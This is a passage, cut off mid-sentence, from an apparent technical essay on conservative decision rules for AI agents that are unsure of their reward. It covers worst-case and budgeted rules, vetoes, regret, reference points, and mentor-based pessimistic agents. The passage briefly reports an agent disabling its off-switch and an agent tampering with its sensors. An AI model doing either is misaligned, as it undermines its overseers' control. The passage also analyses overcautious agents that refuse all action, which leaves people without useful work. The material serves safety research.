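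Turner and colleagues tested an agent with an accurate model of its surroundings in five small grid worlds, and it got the best outcome in all of them. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. In the crate world, five random rewards were enough for a simpler agent that learned without such a model, though those five probably wouldn't include anything like "avoid side effects". Turner and colleagues conclude that the abilities to pursue different rewards tend to rise and fall together, so protecting some of them often protects the ability to pursue the correct one.

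This kind of protection doesn't require the true reward to be in the set. It preserves people's chance to correct the agent later, but it doesn't make the agent do what they want now. If lava destroys the robot, the robot can no longer earn any of the random rewards, so the full penalty λ applies. Walking on grass leaves nearly all its abilities intact, so the penalty is almost zero even if Alice strongly objects. A worst-case agent would stay off the grass if one of its candidate rewards gave grass a suitable weight.

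The penalty strength, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, which also triggered the full penalty and left the agent with 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, finishing the task was still worthwhile. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, and when λ was too small, the agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner.

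## How the number of candidates grows as features split

A short list of features can still produce an enormous candidate set if the features split. Armstrong, for example, describes happiness as a bundle that includes smiling, reporting that one is happy, certain chemicals in the brain and a continuous identity. When such a feature splits, its successors are several narrower features that matched it throughout training but no longer match one another.

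Each candidate includes one successor for every feature, so k features with m successors each give mᵏ candidates. Ten features with three successors each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Grand-Clément's linear program for the worst-case rule has one constraint per candidate, so listing every combination soon becomes impractical.

### One minimum per feature

If the reward is a sum over features, nobody needs the full list. Let Jᵢⱼ(π) be the expected return that policy π earns from feature i when successor j is the right one. The choice of successor for one feature doesn't affect the return from any other, so

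lowest return of π over all mᵏ candidates = minⱼ J₁ⱼ(π) + … + minⱼ Jₖⱼ(π).

This takes k × m returns, or 30 instead of 59,049 for ten features. The shortcut also works during policy search. The planner gives each feature its own lower bound tᵢ, requires Jᵢⱼ(π) ≥ tᵢ for every successor j, and maximises t₁ + … + tₖ. Twenty features then need 60 constraints.

The soft minimum splits up in the same way, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Its possible shortfall is log(n)/β for n candidates, which becomes k log(m)/β when k features have m successors each. At a sharpness β of 1, ten features with three successors each allow a shortfall of 11 points, so the sharpness has to rise with the number of features to keep the shortfall from growing.

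The shortcut of taking each feature's lowest value fails when features interact. Suppose the reward is the number of customers served multiplied by the benefit to each. "Customers served" might mean all 10 people who came in or only the 2 who asked for help, and the benefit might be +1 or −1. The shortcut gives 2 × (−1) = −2, but the worst candidate, in which the agent harms all 10 people, gives 10 × (−1) = −10.

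If features interact only within small groups, designers can treat each group as a single feature. Ten features that interact in five separate pairs have nine joint readings per pair, so the planner computes 45 returns. Interactions across the whole list can make it hard to score even one plan. For example, suppose each feature has an "outward" and an "inward" successor, and the reward drops by 1 for every linked pair in which one feature takes its outward successor and the other takes its inward one. Finding the worst candidate then means dividing the network of features into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

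### A budget for bad outcomes

Even where the shortcut works, it is pessimistic, because the sum of the minimums is the score under a candidate in which every feature takes its worst meaning at once. Suppose a plan earns 1 from each of ten features that turns out well and −2 from each that turns out badly. The plan is worth 10 at best and −20 at worst, so an agent that can get 0 by doing nothing will do nothing. Yet if each feature independently had a one-in-ten chance of turning out badly, all ten would do so only once in ten billion cases. The step-by-step minimum in Lavaland was pessimistic in a similar way, since it could use a different sample at every step.

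Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim offered a compromise in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), a paper in robust optimization, which studies decisions that must work across a set of possible cases. They let at most G of the uncertain quantities take their worst values. In the example, each bad feature lowers the total by 3 points, so the guarantee is 10 − 3G. The agent acts when G is 2, which guarantees 4 points, and when G is 3, which guarantees 1, but not when G is 4, which guarantees −2.

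Scoring a fixed plan under a budget is easy: sort the possible losses dᵢ and subtract the G largest. To choose among policies, a planner can use the identity

sum of the G largest dᵢ = min over z ≥ 0 of [ Gz + Σ max(dᵢ − z, 0) ].

With ten losses of 3 and a budget of two, the formula reaches its minimum of 6 at z = 3. The identity keeps the problem a linear program with a few extra variables. Without it, a planner with twenty features and a budget of five would have to consider 15,504 groups of features that might fail together.

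Bertsimas and Sim also bounded the chance that the guarantee fails. They assumed that the k quantities vary independently, that each is as likely to exceed its expected value by some amount as to fall short by the same amount, and that none moves further than a known limit. The chance that the plan earns less than its guarantee is then at most

exp(−G²/(2k)).

For 10 features and a budget of two, this is 82%, which offers almost no reassurance. Lowering it to 5% takes a budget of about 7.7 for 10 features, 24.5 for 100 and 77 for 1,000. The required budget grows with the square root of the number of features, so with many features the method gives up much less than protecting against the full worst case would.

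This bound is about the plan's total return, which can stay above the guarantee even if more than G features do badly, because others may do better than expected. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet note that bounds on the chance that the guarantee fails can be much tighter than bounds on the chance that the truth lies outside the set. For a related kind of set with radius ρ, they cite the bound exp(−ρ²/2), which doesn't depend on the number of uncertain quantities. It too assumes independent errors that average zero. The guarantee therefore holds if the set contains the truth, but it can also hold when the truth lies outside.

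Features that split may bring no good surprises to offset the bad ones. In the ten-feature example, each feature earns 1 or −2 and never more than 1. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, prove a bound that suits this case better because it only counts bad outcomes. Suppose feature i turns out badly with probability αᵢ, independently of the rest. Let A be the sum of these probabilities and let L = log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad features is at most

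A + (L/3)(1 + √(1 + 18A/L)).

If all ten probabilities are 0.1 and δ is 0.05, this comes to 4.6, so a budget of four is enough for 95% confidence. The bound is somewhat loose. An exact calculation shows that a budget of two covers 93% of cases and three covers 98.7%.

### One cause behind many splits

Splintering often violates the independence assumption, because one change in the setting can affect many features at once. Suppose the agent measures all ten features with the same survey, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the survey becomes meaningless in the new setting. Each feature still has a one-in-ten chance of turning out badly, but now either all ten do or none do. The chance that more than four turn out badly rises from 0.16% to 10%. No budget below ten can cover the case where all ten turn out badly, in which the plan is worth −20.

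The agent's own plan can also cause many features to fail together. The probability bounds assume that each feature's chance of failure is fixed, but an agent that tampers with its sensors raises that chance for every feature those sensors measure. A budget based on past failure rates would then be far too small for the plans that most need checking.

Designers who know which features share a cause can set a budget for causes instead of features. If five features depend on the survey and five have separate sources, a budget of one cause allows all five survey features to fail together, and the guarantee is 5 − 10 = −5. A budget of one feature would give a guarantee of 7. But designers have to identify the common causes in advance.

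### Rectangular sets and hard problems

The same trade-off appears in research on robust Markov decision processes, where a planner seeks a good worst case without knowing the environment's exact dynamics or rewards. An uncertainty set is rectangular if the uncertain values for each state, or each state-action pair, can vary independently of the others. The planner can then work backwards one state at a time, much as it can take the minimum one feature at a time.

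One of Grand-Clément's examples can show how letting uncertain rewards vary separately in each state lowers the reward an agent can guarantee. An unknown number t between 0 and 1 affects the rewards in two states. In the first, the better action earns 1 − t. In the second, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2t − 1. The agent is equally likely to start in either state and acts once. If it takes the better action in the first state and the risky action half the time in the second, its expected reward is ¼ for every t, because any change in t that lowers the expected reward from one state raises it by the same amount from the other. A rectangular set would allow a different t in each state. The better action could then earn 0 in the first state while the risky action earned −1 in the second, so the agent would always choose the safe action and could guarantee only 0.

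The example also shows why a planner can't handle linked values one state at a time. The best action in the second place depends on where else the agent might have started. If the agent is certain to start in the second place, it should always choose the safe action, because the first place no longer offsets the risk.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) used past observations to build a set that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The policy with the best worst case over that set performs at least as well as that worst case with at least the chosen confidence. They also proved that finding this policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. Mannor and colleagues showed that it remains NP-hard when a budget limits how many states can deviate from their expected parameters, even if each state's parameters vary only along a line segment. According to Grand-Clément,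 Si and Wang (2024), the two rectangular kinds are the only tractable models of uncertain transitions if planners make no assumptions about the rewards.

These results don't apply to an agent that is unsure only about its reward. Its expected return is linear in the unknown reward, and Mannor and colleagues prove that their budgeted problem can then be solved in polynomial time, provided that finding the worst reward in each state is tractable. Grand-Clément's linear program also works without a rectangular set. For such an agent, the main difficulty is the number of candidates, and links between them don't make the problem hard by themselves.

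In a new setting, though, an agent may be unsure about both its reward and its environment. Its expected reward then multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown rewards, so the two interact as customers and benefit do. Grand-Clément proves that in this case, if rewards depend on the next state, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, although the set is rectangular.

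Mannor and colleagues found a tractable version in which deviations use up the budget as events unfold and the agent observes each one afterwards. The planner adds the remaining budget to the state and works backwards from the end. They tested this on a simulated shop over 100 days, with occasional rushes of customers. Planning with a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, performed about as well as the optimal policy for a planner who knew about the rushes, and better than planning for no rushes or for one every day. The rushes occurred independently from day to day, so the test met the independence assumption, which would fail if the rushes had a common cause.

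### Searching without a full list

When features interact, a planner can use constraint generation, which starts with a few candidates and adds others only as needed. The planner finds the policy with the best worst case over the current candidates, searches the full set for the candidate under which that policy does worst, adds that candidate and repeats.

In the customer-service example without the "forbid" reward, a planner that starts with only the click reward chooses to automate the surveys, for a score of 10. Of the candidates, well-being gives this plan the lowest score, −5. With clicks and well-being on the list, the planner chooses good service, which scores 6 on both. Good service also scores 6 on smiles, so the search ends without adding the smile reward.

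Each round gives an upper and a lower bound on V(S), the best guarantee for the full set. The value for the short list is the upper bound, because adding candidates never raises the guarantee. The current policy's lowest score over the full set is the lower bound, because no policy can have a higher guarantee than the best one. In the example, the bounds are 10 and −5 after one round and both are 6 after two. When the bounds meet, the current policy is proven optimal for the full set, including candidates the planner never listed.

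This certificate requires an exact search for the worst candidate. With additive features, the planner can find it one feature at a time, and with a budget it can sort the losses. With many interactions, the search can be as hard as the maximum cut problem. If an approximate search finds nothing worse, the policy may be good, or the search may have missed a worse candidate.

Sampling avoids that search. The planner draws N candidates independently from a probability distribution and applies the worst-case rule to the sample. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), bounded the risk that the sample misleads. Let d be the number of quantities that the planner can vary freely, including the guaranteed value itself. The chance that more than a share ε of the distribution gives the chosen policy a score below its guarantee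 is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. This is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

A lottery over five plans has four free probabilities, so d is 5. With 181 samples, the planner can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the distribution falls below the guarantee. The required number of samples is the same for 59,049 candidates as for 3.5 billion, but it depends on the size of the planning problem. An agent with 1,000 states and five actions in each has d = 4,001 and would need about 82,000 samples, more than the full list of candidates for ten features.

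Sampling certifies much less than constraint generation. It limits how often a candidate drawn from the distribution breaks the guarantee, but not how badly. If all 59,049 combinations are equally likely, 181 samples have only a 0.3% chance of including the one in which all ten features take their worst meaning. Missing that combination may be acceptable if it is so improbable, but a common cause could make it much more likely than it is under the sampling distribution.

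### Features that reunite

Designers can also shorten the list by removing improbable combinations, and learning more about the world sometimes shortens it as well. Armstrong's AI police officer and social worker did this by grouping its two goals under a broader one, its programmers' approval. Suppose each of ten features has three possible meanings, and three of the features turn out to be instances of one broader feature that also has three. That leaves eight features, and the number of combinations falls from 59,049 to 6,561.

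A single principle can settle many splits at once. Suppose ten features each split into an outward sign and an inner state, and each candidate rewards one of the two for every feature. That gives 1,024 candidates. If people who care about the inner state in one case care about it in every case, only two candidates remain, one that rewards all the outward signs and one that rewards all the inner states.

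However, merging features removes candidates, and the worst-case rule no longer protects against those. If the police officer's reward becomes whatever the programmers approve of, the set no longer includes a candidate under which enforcing the law matters even when the programmers would rather ignore it.

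## When one extreme candidate decides the outcome

Adding a candidate can make the worst-case rule reject every useful plan, although leaving one out can remove the agent's protection. In the customer-service example, the rule chose good service once the set contained the click, smile and well-being rewards. If we add the "forbid" reward, which gives −100 to every action in the new setting and 0 to doing nothing, each of the four active plans has a lowest score of −100, while doing nothing has a lowest score of 0. Randomizing between acting and doing nothing doesn't help, because acting with probability p has an expected score of −100p under the "forbid" reward. So the agent does nothing, even though the true extension is still in the set and gives good service a score of 6.

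When one candidate alone decides the minimum in this way and rules out every useful policy, it has a veto.

### How little weight a veto needs

By the minimax theorem, some set of probabilities would lead an ordinary expected-reward maximiser to do nothing too. If the "forbid" reward has probability v, good service has an expected reward of

6(1 − v) − 100v = 6 − 106v,

which reaches zero at v = 6/106, or about 5.7%. No other active plan does better as long as well-being has at least a fifteenth of the remaining probability and clicks and smiles share the rest equally. A designer who gave the "forbid" reward a 1% chance would therefore serve people.

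The weight is this small because the penalty is large. With a penalty of −10,000 it would be 0.06%, and with a penalty of −0.01 it would be 99.8%. Even with the smaller penalty, the worst-case rule would do nothing, as if it were almost certain that people wanted no action. A candidate has a veto whenever it ranks every active plan below doing nothing, even if none of its scores are extreme.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) proposes a softer rule for an agent that has probabilities for its candidates. The agent maximises a blend of the ordinary average and the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst outcomes up to a chosen share of the probability. If that share is 5%, an agent that maximises only the conditional value at risk still does nothing whenever the "forbid" reward has a probability above 0.28%. Weighting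 the two measures equally raises this threshold only to 0.54%. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions.

In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) bound how much worse a robot's policy could be than the best one. They object that an absolute worst case focuses on "extreme rewards that may not match the demonstrations". If the absolute values of the feature weights must sum to 1, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature where the robot differs most from the demonstrator. For example, if the differences on three features are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the bound is 0.9, even if the demonstrations suggest that the third feature hardly matters. They instead use a quantile of the probable losses, which ignores the least probable extremes.

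Their objection applies to candidates that explain the demonstrations badly. The "forbid" reward matches every training example, so designers can't reject it for poor fit and would need some other reason to think it improbable.

### Units, zero points, opposition and novelty

If doing nothing scores 0 under every candidate, large units alone can't cause a veto. Multiplying a candidate's scores by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss, so a plan that beats doing nothing under every candidate will still do so after any change of units.

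The units of each reward matter when every option involves a loss under some candidate reward. Suppose customers depend on the service, so doing nothing scores −20 on well-being. If the agent serves people with probability p and otherwise does nothing, its expected score is −20 + 26p on well-being and −100p under the "forbid" reward. The two are equal at p = 20/126, so the worst-case agent serves people about 16% of the time. If someone had recorded the "forbid" penalty as −10 instead of −100, the agent would serve people about 56% of the time.

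The choice of zero point can create or remove a veto even when doing nothing is harmless. Adding a constant c to every "forbid" score in the original table makes acting now score c − 100 and doing nothing score c. The reward still ranks all policies as before. But the worst-case rule now makes the agent serve people with probability c/106, for any c from 0 to 106. The agent never serves them when c is 0 and always does when c is 106. The worst-case rule therefore violates "bonus invariance", the requirement that adding a constant to one column of a table leave the choice unchanged. The lecture slides in TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) include this requirement among the axioms for choosing under uncertainty.

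Direct opposition between two candidates is harder to remove. If the "forbid" reward is replaced with the negative of the well-being reward, the two opposed scores always add up to zero, so the lower one is never positive and the best guarantee is 0. Both doing nothing and a lottery with probability 4/7 on good service and 3/7 on the drug achieve this. The lottery also scores 6.4 on clicks and smiles, so an agent that broke ties by total score would prefer it to doing nothing. Shifting and rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 makes the result worse. The opposed scores then add up to 1, and the best guarantee is ½, which requires an expected well-being of −1 on the original scale. An even lottery between good service and the drug achieves this guarantee.

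A candidate that penalises whatever is new, as the "forbid" reward does, can also veto a plan. Suppose the Lavaland robot finds a giant pot of gold, each sampled reward function is equally likely to reward or penalise gold, and the robot draws 20 independent samples. It goes out of its way for the gold only if all 20 reward it, and the chance of that is about one in a million. Brown and colleagues describe a robot that completely avoids a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. If every available plan involves something unfamiliar, such a robot may not move at all.

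### Rescaling and regret

Rescaling removes differences in both units and zero points. For each candidate, subtract the lowest score in its column of the table and divide by the gap between the highest and the lowest:

| Plan | Click reward | Smile reward | Well-being reward | "Forbid" reward | Lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automate the surveys | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
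| Pay people to smile | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Serve people well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hand out the drug | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The veto has become a five-way tie at 0. An agent that can use lotteries breaks the tie by choosing the lottery with the best guarantee, about 0.40. It then hands out the drug 43% of the time, does nothing 40% of the time and serves people 17% of the time. This lottery is worth about −2.4 under the true extension, so people would be better off with an agent that did nothing.

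Minimising the largest regret is another possible remedy. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* argues that this is a more sensible way to judge policies, because regret penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would do better under the same function.

Minimising the largest regret doesn't remove this veto. Every active plan has a regret of 100 under the "forbid" reward, while doing nothing has a regret of at most 10, from the forgone clicks or smiles. An agent that must choose a single plan therefore does nothing. If it can randomise between plans, it does nothing about 91% of the time and hands out the drug the other 9%, which gives a true value of about −0.7. Regret still depends on each candidate's units.

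Using regret after rescaling does not change the result. After rescaling, the best score under every candidate is 1, so a plan's regret is 1 minus its score. Minimising the largest regret is therefore the same as maximising the lowest score, and it gives the same five-way tie and lottery as rescaling alone.

Regret also has a weakness that the worst-case rule avoids. The Delft slides note that adding an option can change the choice among the old ones, even if the agent rejects the new one. Suppose a sixth plan scores 200 on clicks, −300 on smiles and well-being, and −100 under the "forbid" reward. In raw units, its largest regret is 310, so the agent doesn't choose it. But its click score raises the largest regret to 200 for doing nothing and to 190 for automating the surveys, so an agent that must pick a single plan switches from doing nothing to automating the surveys.

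The axiomatic case for the worst-case rule is weaker than it may seem when the candidates' scores cover separate ranges. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such rules by the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give an example in which one act yields 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, while another yields 1 and 10. The worst-case rule picks the second act, giving up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. Puppe and Schlag show that if every possible payoff in the bad state is below every possible payoff in the good one, a rule that ignores the bad state also satisfies Milnor's axioms.

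Puppe and Schlag make the worst-case rule the only possibility again by adding an axiom and requiring the payoff ranges to overlap, so that the best payoff in each state is strictly higher than the worst payoff in every other. If each candidate counts as a state, the customer-service table doesn't meet this requirement, because the best "forbid" score is 0, which is no higher than the worst click score. Their theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to follow the "forbid" reward.

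### Rewards need a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the worst-case choice is sensitive to zero points because rewards are relative. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions and its designers subtract the second action's features from both. The second action then scores 0 under every candidate, so the worst-case rule chooses the first action only if it scores above 0 under every candidate. Whichever action the designers use as zero becomes the default, and a single candidate that scores the other action below 0 is enough to rule that action out.

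In the customer-service table, the default is doing nothing, because that row contains only zeros. If the designers subtract the scores for good service instead, good service gets 0 under every candidate. The lowest score is then −11 for automating the surveys or paying for smiles, −14 for the drug and −6 for doing nothing, so the rule selects good service. No lottery does better, because every other plan scores lower on well-being. The subtraction leaves each candidate's ranking of the plans unchanged, but the well-being reward alone is now enough to rule out every alternative to good service.

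Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in Lavaland:

- The robot's initial state scores 0 under every candidate. When the robot is very unsure about rewards, it stays where it is or tries to.
- The average behaviour from training scores 0, so the robot tends to imitate what it would have done there.
- Each candidate's scores are measured against log Σ exp(score), summed over all possible paths. A path then does well if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

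In the customer-service table, the log-sum reference is 10.07 for clicks and smiles, 6.00 for well-being and 0 for the "forbid" reward, which is close to the best score available under each candidate. Subtracting the reference is therefore almost the same as measuring regret, and the agent again does nothing if it must choose one plan.

Training behaviour worked best as the reference in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a path like the ones it already knew. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. The comparison was a preliminary test in simple grid worlds, so it is weak evidence about settings that differ more from training. Using good service as the reference gives no protection if the "forbid" reward is correct, because the agent serves people and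 scores −100 on the original scale.

In another grid world, Brown and colleagues found that the reference point changed a robot's route. The robot had one demonstration, which stayed on white squares, and the penalty for red squares was uncertain. When the robot maximised its own conditional value at risk, it took a short cut across a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and the detour crossed more of them. When it maximised its margin over the demonstrator instead, the most cautious version avoided red completely.

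### What full pessimism gains and loses

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example in which an agent must choose among 1,000 actions using a fixed dataset. The first action succeeds 99% of the time and was tried 10,000 times. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and was tried once. At least one of these 999 actions almost certainly succeeded in its only trial, which gives it a perfect record. An agent that relies on the raw averages will therefore almost always choose a bad action, while one that uses a cautious lower estimate for each action will almost always choose the good one.

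They also prove a bound that applies to any choice based on estimated values. The true value that the agent loses is at most

(best true value − highest estimate) + largest overestimate.

In the customer-service example, the true value is the well-being score and the estimate is a plan's lowest score across the candidates:

| Candidate set | Chosen plan | Best true value − highest estimate | Largest overestimate | Actual loss |
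|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clicks and smiles | Hand out the drug | −1 | 15 | 14 |
| Add well-being | Serve people well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add "forbid" as well | Do nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The bound equals the actual loss in all three cases. A missing candidate does harm by leaving a bad plan overrated. The "forbid" reward can't make a plan overrated, but it underrates every good plan. One overrated plan is enough to cause a large loss, whereas underestimates do little harm as long as one good plan keeps a reasonable score. In this example, the "forbid" reward causes a smaller loss than the missing candidate because doing nothing is better for people than the drug. It would cause the larger loss if the drug did them even a little good overall, but still less than good service.

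Buckman and colleagues also make their agents' pessimism adjustable and say that the best setting is generally between none and full. Their guarantee is strongest at full pessimism, so a middle setting has to be justified by typical performance.

They warn that "blind pessimism", such as subtracting the same large constant from every policy's estimate, achieves nothing. The "forbid" reward is nearly blind in this sense because it treats all four active plans alike. If doing nothing were impossible, every remaining plan would have a lowest score of −100, so the worst-case rule would rank good service and the drug equally. Caution is useful only if the candidates penalise some actions more than others.

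### When doing nothing does harm

Whether a veto is safe depends on the task. It looks safe in the table because doing nothing scores 0 under every candidate, and an idle agent may also give people time to notice the problem and correct it. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that sees an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or safely change lanes, while the robot needs less caution. They also mention a car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

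In a factory example from *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, doing nothing is the riskier choice. An agent decides whether to replace parts in an ageing machine without knowing the costs. Replacement is expensive. Leaving the machine alone usually costs little but occasionally causes a very large loss, especially when the machine is old. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the agent that maximised average reward never replaced anything. The most cautious agent always replaced parts in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes in the two stages before it. Considering the worst case leads the agent to act here because inaction has a high cost under some candidates. If designers set the reward for doing nothing to 0 under every candidate, the agent can no longer take that cost into account.

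An agent can at least identify which candidate causes a veto by removing candidates one at a time. In the table, removing the "forbid" reward raises the guarantee from 0 to 6, while removing any other single candidate leaves it at 0. This shows which disagreement matters, but not how to resolve it.

The agent could ask questions to rule out candidate rewards. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* uses yes-or-no questions about whether a particular reward is at least some number, chosen because they could reduce the maximum regret. Here the agent might ask whether serving people is worth at least 0. A "yes" eliminates the "forbid" reward and lowers the smallest achievable maximum regret from 10 to 4 for single plans. A "no" leaves only the "forbid" reward, so doing nothing has no regret.

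This works because the plans in the table have names and a person can understand the question. With an image classifier, designers can show someone the pictures on which two candidates disagree. A more advanced agent might find a conflict between two abstract concepts in its world model that have no human names and that a picture couldn't explain. Its designers could train it to want to find out what people meant and let it work out how to ask. But if that motivation were faulty, detecting the conflict would then provide no independent protection.

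## Deciding which candidates are plausible enough

Designers could leave the "forbid" reward out of the set if they had grounds for calling it implausible. The training data can't supply those grounds. If D is the data, Bayes' rule gives

odds of R₁ against R₂ after D = odds before D × P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂).

When both candidates fit the data equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought the well-being reward was ten times as probable as the "forbid" reward before training should still think so after a million examples. An admission rule, the test that a candidate must pass to enter the set, can therefore separate them only by using a prior, whether explicit or implicit.

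More data can even favour the wrong candidate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theory that a harm signal means harm has occurred with the theory that it means harm has been recorded. The odds between them don't change as long as the recording works. If it ever fails, the data will favour the recording theory, because the data consist of recordings.

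### Thresholds on fit and simplicity

The simplest admission rule keeps every candidate whose training error is within some tolerance of the lowest error. Machine-learning researchers call this set a Rashomon set. All four candidates in the customer-service example have zero error, so even a tolerance of zero admits the "forbid" reward. The rule contains a prior, because designers have to choose which functions to consider. If they consider every function a flexible network can represent, the tolerance places almost no limit on what the admitted candidates imply about new situations.

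A strict threshold can also exclude the true extension. If people mislabelled 5% of the examples, the true extension has 5% error, while a reward for "whatever label people give" has none. A tolerance of 5% keeps both, but it also lets in candidates that reproduce every mistaken label and get an equal number of correctly labelled examples wrong.

Armstrong's weight, exp(−d − c), also takes complexity into account, so a cut-off on it can reject a candidate that fits perfectly. The result depends on the units of the distance d and the complexity c. One natural choice is to let d be −log P(D | r) and c be log 2 times the number of bits in the shortest description of r. The weight is then

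P(D | r) × 2^(−bits),

which is proportional to the posterior probability of r under a prior that halves with each extra bit. With noisy data, though, P(D | r) shrinks for every candidate as examples accumulate, and a fixed cut-off would eventually reject them all. A cut based on shares of the total avoids this.

### Keeping a share of belief

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that makes such a cut. The agent considers a countable class of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow the agent's actions, so a candidate reward function is one part of a world-model. It gives each world-model ν a prior weight w(ν) and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and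 then applies the worst-case rule to those models.

If three world-models have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a 95% cut (β = 0.95) keeps the first two, which total 0.98, and drops the third. The third enters only when β is at least 0.98. Once it is in the set, a low score under it can rule out a plan as easily as a low score under the most probable model.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when the agent's worst-case value is 0, which is the lowest possible value because rewards lie between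 0 and 1.

The theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the models considered, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive number. With probability 1, the agent's value then eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, for any β.

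The safety theorem concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ), the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, leaving that to the mentor if it happens at all, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Since c_E w(μ) is just w(μ_E), the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

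The proof works because data cannot distinguish the true model μ from μ_E before E happens. As long as μ_E is in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds something better or calls the mentor. The remaining danger is that the posterior of μ falls so far that μ_E, whose posterior falls with it, drops out of the set. But the chance that the posterior of μ ever falls to a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%.

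The model μ_E plays the same role as the "forbid" reward, and here it makes the agent safe. When a mentor is available, a veto passes the decision to the mentor instead of leaving the agent idle. If the mentor then causes E and rewards keep arriving, the data refute μ_E, and the agent no longer has that reason to avoid E.

Designers don't need to describe E, but the class has to contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model computable within certain time and memory limits. As a result, their agent is intractable except with very simple model classes, and it avoids unprecedented good events as well as bad ones.

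A strong guarantee also requires a β very close to 1. If w(μ_E) is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of just over 99.999999%. A period of mentor-led training can raise the weight of μ but not c_E.

This agent's class needs to include the true model of whatever actually produces its rewards. If those rewards are survey clicks, the true model is the click model, and including it does nothing to protect people's well-being. Protection against the drug would have to come from the safety theorem, which helps only if the mentor would never hand out the drug.

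### Replacing the cut with a possible disaster

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, dispense with the cut. Their agent averages over all its world-models, giving each a prior weight of 2^(−bits). Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or less. No outcome is worth more than 1, so a probability p of receiving −L forever is enough to bring in the mentor if

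(1 − p) − Lp ≤ −1, which means p ≥ 2/(L + 1).

With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough. An improbable model therefore counts in proportion to its probability, and L determines how much weight the agent gives it.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if an event takes K bits to describe and L is at least 2^(K + C), for a fixed constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit doubles the required L. Unlike the 2020 guarantee, this one has no chance of failure and doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

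A larger L also means more interruptions. With a discount rate γ, the expected number of steps on which the agent yields for safety is at most

(L/(1 − γ)) log(1/w(μ)).

For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, this limit is about 1.4 million steps. The agent is not computable, and like its predecessor, it can't distinguish good novelty from bad. It may never attempt something that no mentor can achieve.

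### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use a set of plausible theories to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. They rank theories by posterior probability and admit a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, an α of 0.05 drops the third theory and an α of 0.01 keeps it. Let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory. If

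α < δ P(τ*),

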